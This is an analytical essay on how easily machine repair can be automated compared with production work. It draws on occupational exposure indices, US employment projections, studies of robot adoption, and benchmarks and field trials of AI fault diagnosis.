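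The broader groups also have similar scores. Production scores 0.11 and installation, maintenance and repair scores 0.10, ranking 16th and 17th of 22 major groups. The components of these scores are nearly identical too. Chatbot use covers 23% of the work in production and 22% in repair, and the completion rates are 91% and 92%. Tomlinson and colleagues warn that their scores depend heavily on the 0.05% cut-off, though the ranking of occupations changes little when they move it. The 0.01 gap between the two groups is too small to support a conclusion.

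Where the Copilot scores differ within these trades, they seem to rise with the amount of information work in the job. People who program computer-controlled machine tools score 0.42, the fifth-highest score of any occupation, although they work in manufacturing. Supervisors of production workers score 0.25. Mechanics who work on electrical and electronic equipment score 0.17, higher than assemblers do. The programmers' high score suggests that the index does not measure how easily a machine could replace manual work.

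Some jobs with the lowest Copilot scores have high scores from Frey and Osborne. Operators of packaging and filling machines score 0.02 for Copilot and 0.98 in Frey and Osborne, and drivers of forklifts and other industrial trucks score 0.013 and 0.93. A chatbot is nearly useless in these jobs, but a robot might be very useful. A mechanic's low Copilot score therefore doesn't show whether robots could do the work.

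The ILO scores are a partial exception, since machinery assemblers score 0.10 higher than machinery mechanics. The ILO classifies the assemblers as "minimal exposure" and the mechanics as "not exposed".

But the gap may come from a small part of the assemblers' work. The ILO also publishes the standard deviation of scores across each occupation's tasks. It is 0.04 for mechanics, so nearly all their tasks scored about the same, but 0.17 for assemblers. Five tasks scoring 0.20 and one scoring 0.62 would produce almost exactly the assemblers' average and standard deviation. If the high-scoring task were something like recording the day's output, the gap would not be evidence about fitting parts together.

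The gap also disappears in other comparisons. Motor vehicle mechanics score 0.18, the same as people who set up and operate metalworking machines, and higher than sewing machine operators (0.15) or general manufacturing labourers (0.12). The classification puts makers and repairers of precision instruments in one occupation, with a single score of 0.21.

So the language-model scores don't reliably rank repair and production. Even the ILO's gap reflects what generative AI could do, while most of the disagreement about repair is about what robots could do.

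### Combining indices, and separating AI from automation

Averaging more indices of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) combined five of them, including the scores from Eloundou and colleagues and from Microsoft, into a single rating with four levels, from "low" to "very high". BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* uses each occupation's rank within each index instead of its raw score, to put the indices on a common scale, and then groups the occupations into the four levels with a clustering algorithm.

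Three of the five indices are theoretical and based on AI no more capable than what existed in mid-2023, and the other two draw on records of chatbot use. None measures what robots can do. BLS cautions that a "low" rating does not mean an occupation is safe from future technological change.

Leanage and Mehdi (2026) took a more useful approach in the Statistics Canada study *Potential occupational exposure to artificial intelligence and automation among certified journeypersons*. They scored the same workers separately for exposure to AI and exposure to automation, covering 19 skilled trades whose workers have completed an apprenticeship or earned a certificate. They used "automation" to mean machines that do simple, routine, non-cognitive tasks.

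The measure of AI exposure is an index that links the abilities an occupation needs to what AI can do. All the trades fell in the less exposed half of occupations. The estimates of automation risk use a 2016 survey that asked individual workers how often their work involved things such as persuading people or physical labor, so two people with the same job title can have different risks.

One study estimated that 20.3% of workers in the trades had at least a 70% chance of their job being automated, compared with 12.8% of other workers. The difference was statistically significant, but the estimate for the trades is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 14.1% to 26.5%.

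The same trades therefore look safer than average from AI but less safe than average from machines. This is further reason not to treat a low AI score as evidence that manual work is hard to automate. But the result doesn't help to rank repair against production, because Leanage and Mehdi report one figure for all the trades, which include both machinists, who make parts, and heavy-duty equipment mechanics, who fix machines. They also compare the trades with all other workers, many of whom work in offices, rather than with factory workers.

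### How much repair a robot-building economy would need

Exposure scores cover the whole labour market, including waiters, teachers and lawyers, but most of those jobs are irrelevant to how fast robots could build more robots. In July 2026 Damon Binder tried to identify the relevant ones.

Binder started from US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and modelled an economy in which robots and computer chips replaced all human labour. That economy mainly reproduced its own machines. Construction, machinery, electrical equipment and computers dominated it, while consumer goods and most services almost disappeared.

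Binder then used O*NET to break the remaining occupations down into work activities, weighted by the number of people who do them, and sorted the activities by what it would take to automate them:

| What the work requires | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only a remote worker | more than half |
| Operating a machine such as a car or crane | 6% |
| Reading instruments, measuring or inspecting | 8% |
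| Movement and manual dexterity | 33% |

This sorting assumes an AI that can already do essentially any job a person could do remotely. The paperwork and much of the reasoning in a mechanic's job therefore go in the top row, and only the hands-on work goes in the bottom row.

Binder also divided the hands-on work by occupation. Factory jobs accounted for about half of it, outdoor work in uncontrolled conditions for 32%, and maintenance and repair occupations for 18%. Binder considered the repair jobs particularly hard to automate, for much the same reasons discussed in the previous section.

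Unlike the chatbot indices, this breakdown separates repair from production, based on Binder's judgement about where people work and what their jobs are like. Binder did not test how well robots could do the jobs in each group, so the percentages measure how much of each kind of work there is, not how hard it is to automate.

Binder also put installation, maintenance and repair tasks at about 6% of all labour, which matches the other figures, since 18% of 33% is 5.9%. But counts of occupations and tasks measure different things, so they may not agree.

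A hypothetical plant has 90 machine operators and 10 mechanics. The operators spend a tenth of their time clearing jams and fixing their machines. The mechanics spend half of their time on repairs and the rest on routine servicing and records. Repair is 10% of the plant's labour when counted by occupation, but 14% when counted by task, because the operators do as much repair work as nine full-time repairers and the mechanics as much as five. If the operators did no repairs, the share by task would be 5%.

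Binder also points out that factory workers do some repairs and that much of what maintenance workers do is routine servicing. Counting occupations may therefore overstate the difficult work in maintenance jobs and miss some of it in factory jobs.

The 6% figure also includes installing new equipment, which is closer to production than to repair, and leaves out reasoning about faults, which Binder treats as work for the AI. If the mechanics in this economy spent half their time on hands-on work, 6% of labour in hands-on tasks would mean 12% in total. The difference matters if software turns out to be worse at diagnosis than Binder assumes.

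The weights also come from the present US workforce, and robots might wear out faster or slower than the machines it maintains. Binder concludes that the hardest tasks would probably not delay growth by much, but that conclusion depends both on how the remaining work gets done and on its share of the total.

### Cost, reliability and variation within a task

Raters may judge that a machine could do a task even if no one would pay for the machine. The robot in the previous section that freed corroded impellers could do the job but never paid for itself. A study based only on what the technology could do would count that task as automatable. Leanage and Mehdi note that employers in general may keep human workers for financial, legal or institutional reasons even when a machine could replace them.

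The scores also contain very little information about reliability. The 92% completion rate for repair in the Copilot data comes from a language model judging whether the chatbot had completed what the user asked for. Nobody checked whether a machine ran afterwards. The rate is also a rough measure of whether the chatbot completed the request, because people who judged similar conversations agreed only weakly with the model and with each other.

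BLS notes that all five of its sources treat an occupation as a set of independent parts and ignore bottlenecks. This seems especially unsuitable for repair, where each step depends on the one before. If a robot could do nine of the ten steps in rebuilding a pump but couldn't free the impeller, averaging over the steps would give the job a score of 0.9, but a mechanic would still have to travel to the site.

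Finally, a single task label can cover jobs of very different difficulty. "Repair machinery" might mean swapping a plug-in sensor or cutting a seized shaft out of a 30-year-old pump. If 80 of 100 repairs are one-hour swaps and the other 20 are difficult eight-hour jobs, a rater who pictures a typical repair will think of a swap and may call the task automatable. But the swaps take 80 of the 240 hours, so a robot that did every swap would save only a third of the human repair hours.

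## Maintenance jobs in factories that automated production

Employment records show what employers did, unlike exposure scores, which are estimates by people or software of what machines could do. If repair is harder to automate than production, factories that automated should have kept their mechanics while cutting assembly workers. US employment figures somewhat fit this pattern. But the number of mechanics also depends on how many machines need maintenance, so a growing repair workforce is weaker evidence than it first appears.

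### Mechanics and assemblers in the United States

The US had 357,000 industrial machinery mechanics and machinery maintenance workers in 2010, according to an archived government careers page, *Industrial Machinery Mechanics and Maintenance Workers*. By 2025 it had about 506,600, an increase of 42%. Over the same period, total US employment grew by 19% from the 2010 figure of 143 million given in *Employment by occupation*, and manufacturing employment grew by about a tenth. Some of the growth in maintenance jobs was probably recovery, because factories were still coming out of a deep recession in 2010.

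The table shows the latest counts and ten-year projections. The figures for the two maintenance occupations run from 2025 to 2035 and come from *Industrial Machinery Mechanics* and *Maintenance Workers, Machinery*, where the careers site Assessment.com reproduces the official data. The figures for assemblers run from 2024 to 2034 and come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Assemblers and Fabricators*.

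| Occupation | Latest count | Projection ten years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial machinery mechanics | 446,900 | 526,600 | +17.8% |
| Machinery maintenance workers | 59,700 | 58,600 | −1.9% |
| All assemblers and fabricators | 1,885,400 | 1,874,200 | −0.6% |
| Engine and other machine assemblers (part of the row above) | 38,400 | 30,300 | −21% |

That works out to about 27 maintainers for every 100 assemblers now and 31 in the mid-2030s. Nearly all of the increase comes from growth in the number of maintainers, since the number of assemblers hardly changes. The broader occupational groups show a similar pattern. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) forecasts that installation, maintenance and repair jobs will grow by 5.4% by 2035, while production jobs will shrink by 0.4%.

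CareerFitter's *Industrial Machinery Mechanic, Machinery Maintenance Worker, or Millwright* gives the official counts of mechanics and maintenance workers for 2022. By 2025, the number of mechanics had risen by 11%, while the number of maintenance workers, who mostly do routine servicing, had fallen by 6%. We would expect this if routine servicing were easier to automate, or to design out, than fixing breakdowns.

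This is weak evidence, though, because the smaller occupation has only about 60,000 workers, and one plant may call someone a mechanic whom another would call a maintenance worker. The forecast for the smaller occupation is also unstable. In *Industrial Machinery Mechanics, Machinery Maintenance Workers, and Millwrights*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected 8% growth in machinery maintenance workers from 2023 to 2033, but two years later it projected a decline.

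A more basic problem with using the projections as evidence about repair is that they partly assume the answer. BLS expects more jobs for mechanics because it expects factories to install more automated machinery and to need people to keep it running. It does not test whether robots could do that work. BLS also assumes that technology will advance at about its historical pace, and warns that if progress is much faster, its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results".

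So far, the official forecasts have predicted too few maintenance jobs. *Industrial Machinery Mechanics, Machinery Maintenance Workers, and Millwrights*, a copy of an older forecast, projects an increase of 32,400 jobs, from 476,100 in 2016 to 508,500 in 2026. (Millwrights install, move and dismantle heavy machinery.) BLS already counted 530,800 jobs in the three occupations in 2023.

Pay gives some idea of whether maintainers were scarce. The median for mechanics and maintenance workers was $44,160 in 2010. By May 2024 it was $63,760 for mechanics and $60,500 for maintenance workers, an increase of around 40%, roughly in line with consumer prices. Employers therefore seem to have found over 40% more maintainers without raising real pay. But employment took 15 years to grow that much, at a little over 2% a year. If the number of robots doubled every year or two, the number of repairers would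 have to grow far faster, unless each robot needed much less repair.

### Studies of robot adoption

National totals mix factories that bought robots with factories that didn't, so economists have tried to isolate the effect of the robots, mostly by comparing places.

*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) compared local labour markets across the US. It measured each area's exposure to robots by combining the area's mix of industries with the spread of robots through each industry. For example, if a fifth of an area's workers make cars, and the car industry adds ten robots per thousand workers, cars contribute two robots per thousand workers to the area's exposure. Because this calculation uses industry-wide trends, it does not depend on whether a local employer was already in trouble when it bought robots.

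In an earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points, and wages by 0.25% to 0.5%. In the hypothetical car-making area, the share in work would fall by 0.36 to 0.68 points. The most exposed areas had not followed a different trend before 1990, which makes it more likely that robots caused the difference. Robohub's *How many jobs do robots really replace* gives the published estimate as about 3.3 workers replaced nationally for each robot added in manufacturing.

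This is good evidence that robots replaced workers but weak evidence about mechanics, because the figure of 3.3 is a net effect. The net loss would be 3.3 jobs if each robot displaced 3.5 production workers and created a fifth of a mechanic's job, or if each robot displaced 3.3 production workers and created no maintenance work.

Germany has many more robots per worker than the US, and its social insurance records let researchers follow individual workers. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) used a similar measure of exposure and found that robots displaced manufacturing jobs, but new jobs in services fully offset the loss. *German Robots*, an earlier version of the study, estimated that each robot displaced two manufacturing jobs.

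The German losses fell mostly on young people who would otherwise have entered manufacturing. Workers already in the plants were more likely to keep their jobs, which Dauth and colleagues attribute to their taking over new tasks in the same plants. Some may have moved from running machines to looking after robots, but the new tasks could equally have been programming, quality control or planning, so the finding is at most weak evidence that production workers moved into maintenance.

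In the earlier version, Dauth and colleagues also found that earnings fell mainly for medium-skilled machine operators, while highly skilled managers gained. Mechanics are medium-skilled too, at least by formal education, so the result suggests that workers' tasks mattered as well as their training. Only a separate estimate for mechanics would show whether they escaped the losses.

Deng, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Robots, Occupations, and Worker Age*, followed employment in German manufacturing plants before and after they adopted robots. The effects on employment were more favourable in occupations with less routine work, and no occupational group lost jobs overall. If repairing machines counts as nonroutine, as the definitions of Autor, Levy and Murnane imply, this is consistent with mechanics keeping their jobs when plants adopt robots. However, engineers and managers also do nonroutine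 work, so the result may not reflect what happened to mechanics. Plants that buy robots are often expanding, too, which could explain why they did not cut jobs.

### Factories that run unattended

If any factories have eliminated repair work, they should be "lights-out" or "dark" factories, which companies describe as running with nobody inside. The best-known example belongs to FANUC, a Japanese company whose robots build other robots. The magazine *Business 2.0* reported in 2003 that the plant had operated this way since 2001, made about 50 robots a day and could run unsupervised for up to 30 days. The report quoted a FANUC vice president, so it is closer to a company statement than to an independent check.

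Running unattended for 30 days may only mean that repairs wait until people come back. If a plant had 100 machines, each failing on average once every 4,000 operating hours like the pump in the introduction, about 16 would stop during 30 days without repairs. If the machines worked independently, the plant would lose only about 8% of its output over the month, which an owner might accept. But if they formed a single line in which every machine depended on the others, the first failure would stop everything, after 40 hours on average. An unattended plant therefore needs very reliable machines, spare machines, or stocks of parts between the stages, but it doesn't need robots that can do repairs.

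Independent reporters have sometimes found more people working in automated factories than popular accounts claim. In a common account of Philips's highly automated electric shaver plant in Drachten, the Netherlands, 128 robots work with only nine people, who check quality at the end of the line. John Markoff, who reported from the plant for *The New York Times* in 2012, also counted 128 robot arms but put the staff at several dozen workers per shift, which was still only about a tenth as many as at a sister plant in China.

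Chinese companies have made the more recent claims. Xiaomi announced in 2024 that its new phone factory in the Changping district of Beijing could run around the clock and make ten million phones a year, with all its key processes automated. The company's claim is about production processes, so the factory could have a large team of technicians on call or almost none.

None of these accounts gives a separate figure for maintenance staff. They show that a plant can make things for hours or weeks with few or no people on the production line, but not how many hours of human repair each machine needs in a year.

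### Three explanations for a rising share of maintainers

The simplest explanation for the US figures is that machines took over production tasks but could not take over repair, so repairers became a larger share of the remaining workers.

Another possibility is that factories have more machines to repair. Each robot that replaces an assembler adds a machine that can break, so the number of mechanics could rise even if repair were becoming easier to automate.

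The ratio of mechanics to operators can be misleading because it can rise even when a plant automates much of its repair work. Suppose a plant has 100 operators, 50 machines and 5 mechanics, so each mechanic looks after ten machines. The owner then buys 20 robots and cuts the operators to 40. If each machine still needs as much human repair as before, the plant needs 7 mechanics, and the ratio rises from 5 mechanics per 100 operators to 17.5. If the owner also automates half of the repair work on every machine, the plant needs only the equivalent of 3.5 mechanics, but the ratio is 8.75 per 100, still three-quarters higher than at the start.

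The ratio can also rise without any automation. If a country moves its most labour-intensive assembly abroad and keeps its most heavily mechanised plants, the remaining factories will have more mechanics per assembler. Outside contractors also complicate the count, because a factory that hands its repairs to them reduces its own maintenance staff without reducing the repair work. According to BLS, only 52% of the people in the three maintenance occupations work in manufacturing. Another 13% work in wholesale trade and 10% in firms that repair commercial and industrial machinery.

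Forecasts for general maintenance and repair workers support the explanation that mechanics' jobs are growing because factories have more machines. These workers look after buildings as well as equipment, and they also do varied hands-on work in awkward places. If the difficulty of automation alone drove employment, their numbers should be growing quickly too. But BLS projects growth of only 4% for them between 2025 and 2035, about the average for all occupations, against 17.8% for industrial machinery mechanics. The main reason seems to be that factories are adding machines faster than the country is adding buildings. This comparison uses only two forecasts, and although it may explain the greater demand for mechanics, it doesn't show how easily a robot could replace either group.

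Demand affects assembly jobs in the same way. BLS expects 5% more electrical and electronic assemblers by 2034 because industries such as batteries and semiconductors are growing. This increase is not evidence that electronics are harder to assemble than engines.

The remaining explanation is that companies automated production first because it offered larger savings. US assemblers earned a median of $43,570 in May 2024. Multiplying that by the number of jobs gives a rough total of about $82 billion a year, compared with about $31 billion for mechanics and machinery maintenance workers. Assemblers are also only some of the production workers whom a machine might replace, and their work is far more repetitive than maintenance work. An engineer with a limited budget would usually have started with the production line, even if a repair robot had been no harder to build.

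However, a mechanic earns about 46% more than an assembler, and a breakdown can stop a whole line. If robots have already cut production costs as far as they easily can, repair should become a more attractive target for automation, and the delay in automating it would be temporary. The delay could last much longer if repair is technically hard to automate.

These explanations are compatible, and all of them are probably partly true, but they have different implications for a growing stock of robots. If the number of machines explains most of the increase, the repair hours per machine matter more than the share of maintainers, and designers might reduce those hours by making machines more reliable. If companies automated production first only because it would save more money, they might automate repair quickly once it became the main remaining cost. Human repairers would be needed in the long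 term only if repair is technically hard to automate.

### Data that would separate the explanations

The most useful missing number is how many hours people spend repairing each machine per year, tracked for the same kind of machine over a decade or more. Official statistics count maintenance workers but not the machines they maintain. Many plants, however, log every repair in maintenance software, with the machine, the fault and the hours spent. If the hours per machine in those records held steady while the number of machines grew, the additional machines would explain the extra mechanics. Falling hours would mean that each machine needed less human repair work, even though the number of maintenance jobs rose.

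The records of repair hours would need to include contractors' hours, each machine's age and the number of failures. A plant full of new robots may need little repair in its early years and much more later. Repair hours can also fall because machines break less often, modules are quicker to swap, or a robot does part of the repair. Only the last of these is automation of repair.

Even good records of hours could not show whether people still do most repairs because repair is technically harder to automate or because automating production is worth more. To find out, researchers would need to study repairs that are worth as much to automate as production, such as one that recurs thousands of times a year on identical machines, or one where every hour of downtime is very expensive. If robots have taken over those repairs, cost probably explains much of the delay elsewhere. If companies have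 spent heavily on automating them and people still do the work, technical difficulty is the more likely explanation.

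## Tests of AI at diagnosing faults

Researchers can test diagnosis separately from physical repair, without using a robot. They give software the symptoms of a known fault and check whether it names the right cause. Employment records don't separate the two skills, so they cannot show whether mechanics keep their jobs because worn machines are hard to understand or because the machines are hard to handle.

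### Choosing which test to do first

A technician facing a broken machine starts with a list of possible causes and an estimate of how likely each one is. These estimates, called prior probabilities, come from experience and from records of past failures. Each test rules out causes or changes their probabilities. A good technician chooses the tests that narrow the list most for the time and money they take.

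Entropy measures how much uncertainty is left:

entropy = sum over all causes of p × log₂(1/p)

Here p is the probability of a cause, and entropy is measured in bits. Two equally likely causes have an entropy of 1 bit, four have 2 bits, and a known cause has 0 bits.

Suppose a motor stops because of exactly one of four faults. The probabilities are 0.5 for a seized bearing, 0.25 for a blown fuse, 0.15 for a broken control wire and 0.1 for a burnt-out winding. The entropy is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.41 + 0.33, or about 1.74 bits.

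If there is a perfect test for each cause, testing the bearing gives the most information. Half the time the test finds the fault, leaving no uncertainty. Otherwise three causes remain, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and an entropy of 1.49 bits. The average remaining entropy is therefore 0.74 bits, which is 1 bit less than before the test. If the bearing is fine, the fuse has a 50% chance of being the cause, so testing it gives another bit. If the fuse is also fine, testing the wire identifies the cause.

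But some tests take much longer than others:

| Test | Minutes | Bits | Bits per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing (uncouple the motor first) | 40 | 1.00 | 0.025 |
| Fuse | 2 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Control wire | 10 | 0.61 | 0.061 |
| Winding | 10 | 0.47 | 0.047 |

The fuse now comes first, although it is only half as likely as the bearing to be the cause, followed by the wire and then the winding. If all three are fine, the bearing must be at fault and needs no test. This order takes 15.5 minutes on average, compared with 43.5 minutes for starting with the bearing.

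Real tests are often imperfect. Suppose the technician can spend a minute trying to turn the shaft by hand. A seized bearing makes it feel stiff 90% of the time, but a good bearing also feels stiff 20% of the time. A stiff shaft therefore raises the probability of a seized bearing from 50% to 82%. The check requires physical contact and yields only 0.4 bits, but it is so quick that a minute spent on it is nearly as useful as a minute spent checking the fuse.

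The LessWrong optimist's claim that a repairer's reasoning is a simple algorithm is true of this example. But the example includes the list of causes, their probabilities and the tests, and getting these is much of the difficulty on a real machine.

### Expert systems and model-based diagnosis

In the early 1980s General Electric built DELTA, or CATS-1, an expert system to help railway workshops troubleshoot diesel-electric locomotives. An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, and the developers drew several hundred of these from a senior field service engineer. A mechanic answered questions on a screen, and once the program had identified the fault, it could show drawings and film of the repair from a video disc.

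*Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (Johan de Kleer and Brian Williams, 1987) describes a program that used a description of how a device's parts connect and what each part does when it works, rather than rules about particular faults. Suppose one part doubles a number and the next adds 3. With an input of 4, the output should be 11. If it is 13, at least one of the two parts is faulty. If the value measured between them is 8, the doubler worked correctly and the adder is faulty. The program could handle several simultaneous faults. It chose each measurement to minimize the expected remaining entropy, a method similar to the first calculation for the motor.

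Both kinds of system stayed narrow because people had to supply the knowledge for each new machine. GE's rules covered the locomotive faults that its engineer knew about. De Kleer and Williams's method needed an accurate model of the device, which is much easier to write for a digital circuit than for a corroded pump. A leak or a stray wire can also create a connection that the model doesn't include. The number of possible states also grows quickly with the number of parts. A device with 20 parts, each either good or faulty, has over a million.

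AI can now do some of this preparation. The Japanese industrial company Hitachi has developed software that reads the flowcharts and tables in equipment manuals and turns them into a Bayesian network, which is a map of causes, symptoms and checks with probabilities attached. The underlying idea is the same as in the motor example. The software saves engineers from writing the map by hand, but it starts from what is in the manual.

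### Questions about plant records

Another advantage of language models over the older systems is that they have already learned a lot about machines in general, so nobody has to write rules before asking them about a fault. Many of the tests have used written questions.

*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 140 questions of the kind that plant staff ask, a simulated sensor database and four specialised AI agents. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) reports that the benchmark now has 467 scenarios and that GPT-4 scored 91 out of 139, or about 65%. GPT-4.1, the strongest model on the benchmark's 2026 leaderboard, also scores about 65%.

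The models tested date from 2023 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what AI can do now. The failures are concentrated in questions that require counting across documents, combining data from several sources or working out how pieces of equipment relate to one another. These skills have little to do with finding faults, and a maintenance planner needs them more than a mechanic does.

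FailureSensorIQ, a 2025 benchmark by Constantinides and colleagues, is closer to diagnosis. It tests whether models can match sensor readings to failures, and whether they still answer correctly when the questions are changed. But a fact such as "a worn bearing causes vibration" is the kind found in a manual's troubleshooting table. A technician still has to work out whether a particular pump has a worn bearing or a loose bolt.

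### Finding a fault by testing

A more realistic test lets the AI choose what to check next. *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (McCabe, Lukens and Huang, 2026) simulates an espresso machine with nine possible faults, including a dead heating element, a stuck thermostat and scale in the pipes. The agent has ten turns to find the fault. It sees readings from all eight sensors and makes a guess. If the guess is wrong, it chooses one of four actions, such as descaling the machine or running the pump against a sealed outlet, and one sensor to read afterwards.

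McCabe and colleagues tested 12 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest first-guess accuracy, at 61.1%, while three smaller open-weight models scored between 12.6% and 14.7%. Random guessing would score about 11%. Given more turns, the better models usually found the right answer quickly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet needed an average of 1.74 turns, compared with five for random guessing without repeating wrong answers.

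In the simulation, the agent learns immediately that a guess is wrong, and guessing has no penalty. A mechanic may find out only by fitting a new part and restarting the machine. If each wrong guess took an hour, the difference between 1.74 turns and five would be more than three hours per fault, and getting the first guess right would matter much more than it does in the simulation.

Some of the errors look like failures of reasoning. A dead heating element and a thermostat stuck off both leave the boiler cold, but the terminals still have voltage only when the element is dead. The models often confused the two even though they had the voltage reading. The weaker models also seemed to lose track of what they had already ruled out. When McCabe and colleagues added a running list of attempted and remaining faults to the prompt, these models ran out of turns in fewer than 8% of cases.

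The researchers also asked each model the first question repeatedly and measured the entropy of its answers. The models needed 2.46 turns on average to find the fault when their answers were mostly the same, but 4.85 when the answers varied a lot, which is hardly better than guessing by elimination. So a repair system might be able to recognise many of its hard cases in advance and call a person.

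None of the 12 models was among the strongest available by the end of 2026, and a newer model might do much better. But newer models did not always do better in this test, as Claude 5 Sonnet averaged 2.26 turns, more than its predecessor.

### Combining language models with specialist software

Factories already have specialised software for reading vibration or process data, so a language model doesn't have to do the whole diagnosis. It could combine the software's output with manuals and technicians' notes.

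Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, tested seven recent language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on simulated faults in a chemical plant. Each model examined 150 runs of the plant and chose among six classes of fault. The models' average accuracy was 64.67% on their own and 77.43% when they also saw a specialist program's diagnosis. The specialist program alone scored 83.33%.

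The specialist was a simple statistical model trained on earlier runs of the same plant. Kim chose it partly because it made enough mistakes for the language models to correct, but adding a language model made the diagnosis worse.

The two sources had complementary strengths, since at least one was right 92.76% of the time. But the language models often failed to defer when they should have. In 140 of the 295 cases where the model was wrong on its own and the specialist was right, the model did not switch to the right answer. The specialist led it to abandon a right answer much less often, in 15 of 99 cases.

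This is some evidence against the idea that general intelligence makes specialised diagnostic software unnecessary. *Agentic4PDM* (2026) offers similar evidence. Two existing methods based on AI agents did worse than the best general-purpose models for time-series data, although the paper's own agent system did better than both.

Language models may be more useful for building specialist programs than for replacing them. Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026), in *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, gave AI agents data from equipment such as bearings, gearboxes, wind turbines and trucks. Each agent had two hours to write a program, which the researchers then ran on machines or operating conditions the agent had never seen. Eight of the 24 datasets involved classifying a machine's condition, and most of the others involved predicting its remaining life or estimating wear.

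The score is the percentage of a simple baseline program's error that the agent's program removes. If the baseline misclassifies 20% of cases and the agent's program misclassifies 11.4%, the score is 43. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, averaged 43 in runs from September and October 2026. On four of the datasets, the researchers also compared Astra's own design with 30 implementations of published methods, and only six beat it.

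An agent can write a diagnostic program for a machine in about half an hour of active work, so an engineer no longer has to spend months on each one. This weakens one of the main reasons older diagnostic systems stayed narrow. But the agent isn't fully reliable, since nearly one in ten of Astra's programs did worse than the baseline.

The agents also needed data from the specific machines. When Chen and colleagues had them plan a program from the documentation alone, Astra's plans were only about 1.5 points better than a weaker agent's, compared with 6 to 13 points when the agents could study the data. New robot designs have few recorded failures, so they would benefit less from such agents at first.

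### Results from factories

In April 2025, Hitachi (2025) announced a trial of a fault-diagnosis agent at a factory in Sakai, Japan, owned by the air-conditioner maker Daikin. The agent was supposed to answer within ten seconds with more than 90% accuracy. The trade publication Cooling Post reported that these figures came from an earlier proof of concept, and that Daikin wanted the agent to be at least as good as one of its typical maintenance engineers.

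Daikin turned its equipment drawings into a knowledge graph, a map of how the parts relate, and combined it with its maintenance records. General-purpose AI identified the cause of a fault only 67% of the time, according to Hitachi. The general model's lower accuracy suggests that much of what it lacked was knowledge of the particular factory, which is easier to fix than poor reasoning. But these are Hitachi's own figures, and the goal of matching a typical engineer doesn't show how well one would do on the same faults.

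General-purpose models scored around two-thirds in the Daikin work, in Kim's chemical plant test and on AssetOpsBench. The tasks and models differ too much for this to be more than a coincidence. None of these tests, nor the espresso and machine-data tests, includes a score for experienced technicians, so two-thirds might be terrible or better than most mechanics would do from the same readings.

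Advice can also be unsafe even when it names the right fault. In *AI-driven troubleshooting for TrueBeam systems*, Knill, Devan and colleagues (2026) built a GPT-4.1 chatbot from 1,394 fault records for radiotherapy machines. It answered in about 7.5 seconds. Four physicists rated its answers, and it was good at finding similar past faults and recognising when it had no relevant records.

The model sometimes put steps in the wrong order, which could invalidate a calibration. Some of its instructions told the user to switch on the beam without first checking that the patient had left the room. A newer model or a better prompt might avoid this mistake, but it is still serious for unsupervised repair because a robot following the instructions might not detect the omission.

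### Technicians with and without AI

Trials with people are better evidence of how much labour AI could save, but there are few, and the one with the cleanest design didn't use a working AI.

In *Evaluating Technicians' Workload and Performance in Diagnosis for Corrective Maintenance*, Shin, Rothrock and Prabhu (2024) gave 45 people a circuit with nine parts, four of them faulty. The circuit imitated a door sensor on a computer-controlled machine tool. One group of 15 had no help, another had a fault tree (a fixed sequence of checks), and the third had an "AI" that showed the probability that each part had failed.

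| | No help | Fault tree | "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to finish | 390 s | 477 s | 563 s |
| Parts checked | 6.6 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Good parts replaced, per person | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.46 |

The people without help were the fastest. However, the researchers had assigned the AI's probabilities at random, while ensuring that anyone who followed them would need eight checks. A real diagnostic aid would presumably do better. Shin and colleagues also recruited the unaided group later, and the participants were mostly inexperienced students. The differences in the number of wrongly replaced parts could easily be due to chance. So the trial is mainly a warning that following advice on a screen takes time, and that bad advice can be worse than none.

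AI did help people repair robots in *SPINE* (Ham, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The researchers planted faults in two models of remote-controlled, two-armed robot by unplugging cables, fitting broken cameras, entering wrong network addresses and, in one case, leaving the emergency stop pressed. Robotics novices then used SPINE to try to fix the robots. This AI system examined the software, chose each step and told the novice what to do with the hardware. Other people tried to fix the same faults using their own expertise and Claude Code, an ordinary AI coding assistant.

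On the first robot, the novices with SPINE fixed every fault in an average of 10 minutes 20 seconds. The comparison group fixed 76% and took 14 minutes 51 seconds. On the second robot, nearly everyone fixed every fault, but SPINE cut the average time from 12 minutes 30 seconds to 7 minutes 48 seconds.

Both groups had AI, so the trial compares two ways of organising AI help and doesn't measure how much AI helps overall. SPINE had also studied each robot while it still worked, and the times exclude that preparation. SPINE was tested only three times on each scenario. All the faults were bad settings, missing connections or replaceable components, and none involved wear or corrosion.

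When the faults on the first robot were purely physical, such as a loose cable, both groups fixed all of them. SPINE's advantage in the number of faults fixed came entirely from cases that involved software. In the two scenarios with only software faults, the comparison group fixed 36% and 57% of the faults. This fits the pattern that AI helps most where the evidence is already digital.

Ham and colleagues also ran SPINE without its prepared instructions for checking the hardware. It still fixed every software fault, but it spent 45 minutes on the robot with the pressed emergency stop without solving the problem. Although they ran this version only once per scenario, it is a good example of an AI system that could fix the software but needed instructions for checking the hardware.

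The largest field study concerns a slightly different decision, whether a truck needs repair before it breaks down. Harris and Yellen (2024), in *Decision-Making with Machine Prediction*, studied several hundred technicians at a US company that introduced AI alerts in 2020 for risks such as overheating or a coolant leak. The alerts used only sensor data that the technicians could already see, but a truck produces about 4,000 readings a day and a technician typically looks after 30 to 60 trucks.

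Harris and Yellen estimated that, given one truck that was about to break down and one that wasn't, the technicians would have told them apart correctly 60% of the time before the alerts and 70% afterwards. They estimated the saving at $240 to $480 per truck per year, mostly from avoiding unnecessary repairs.

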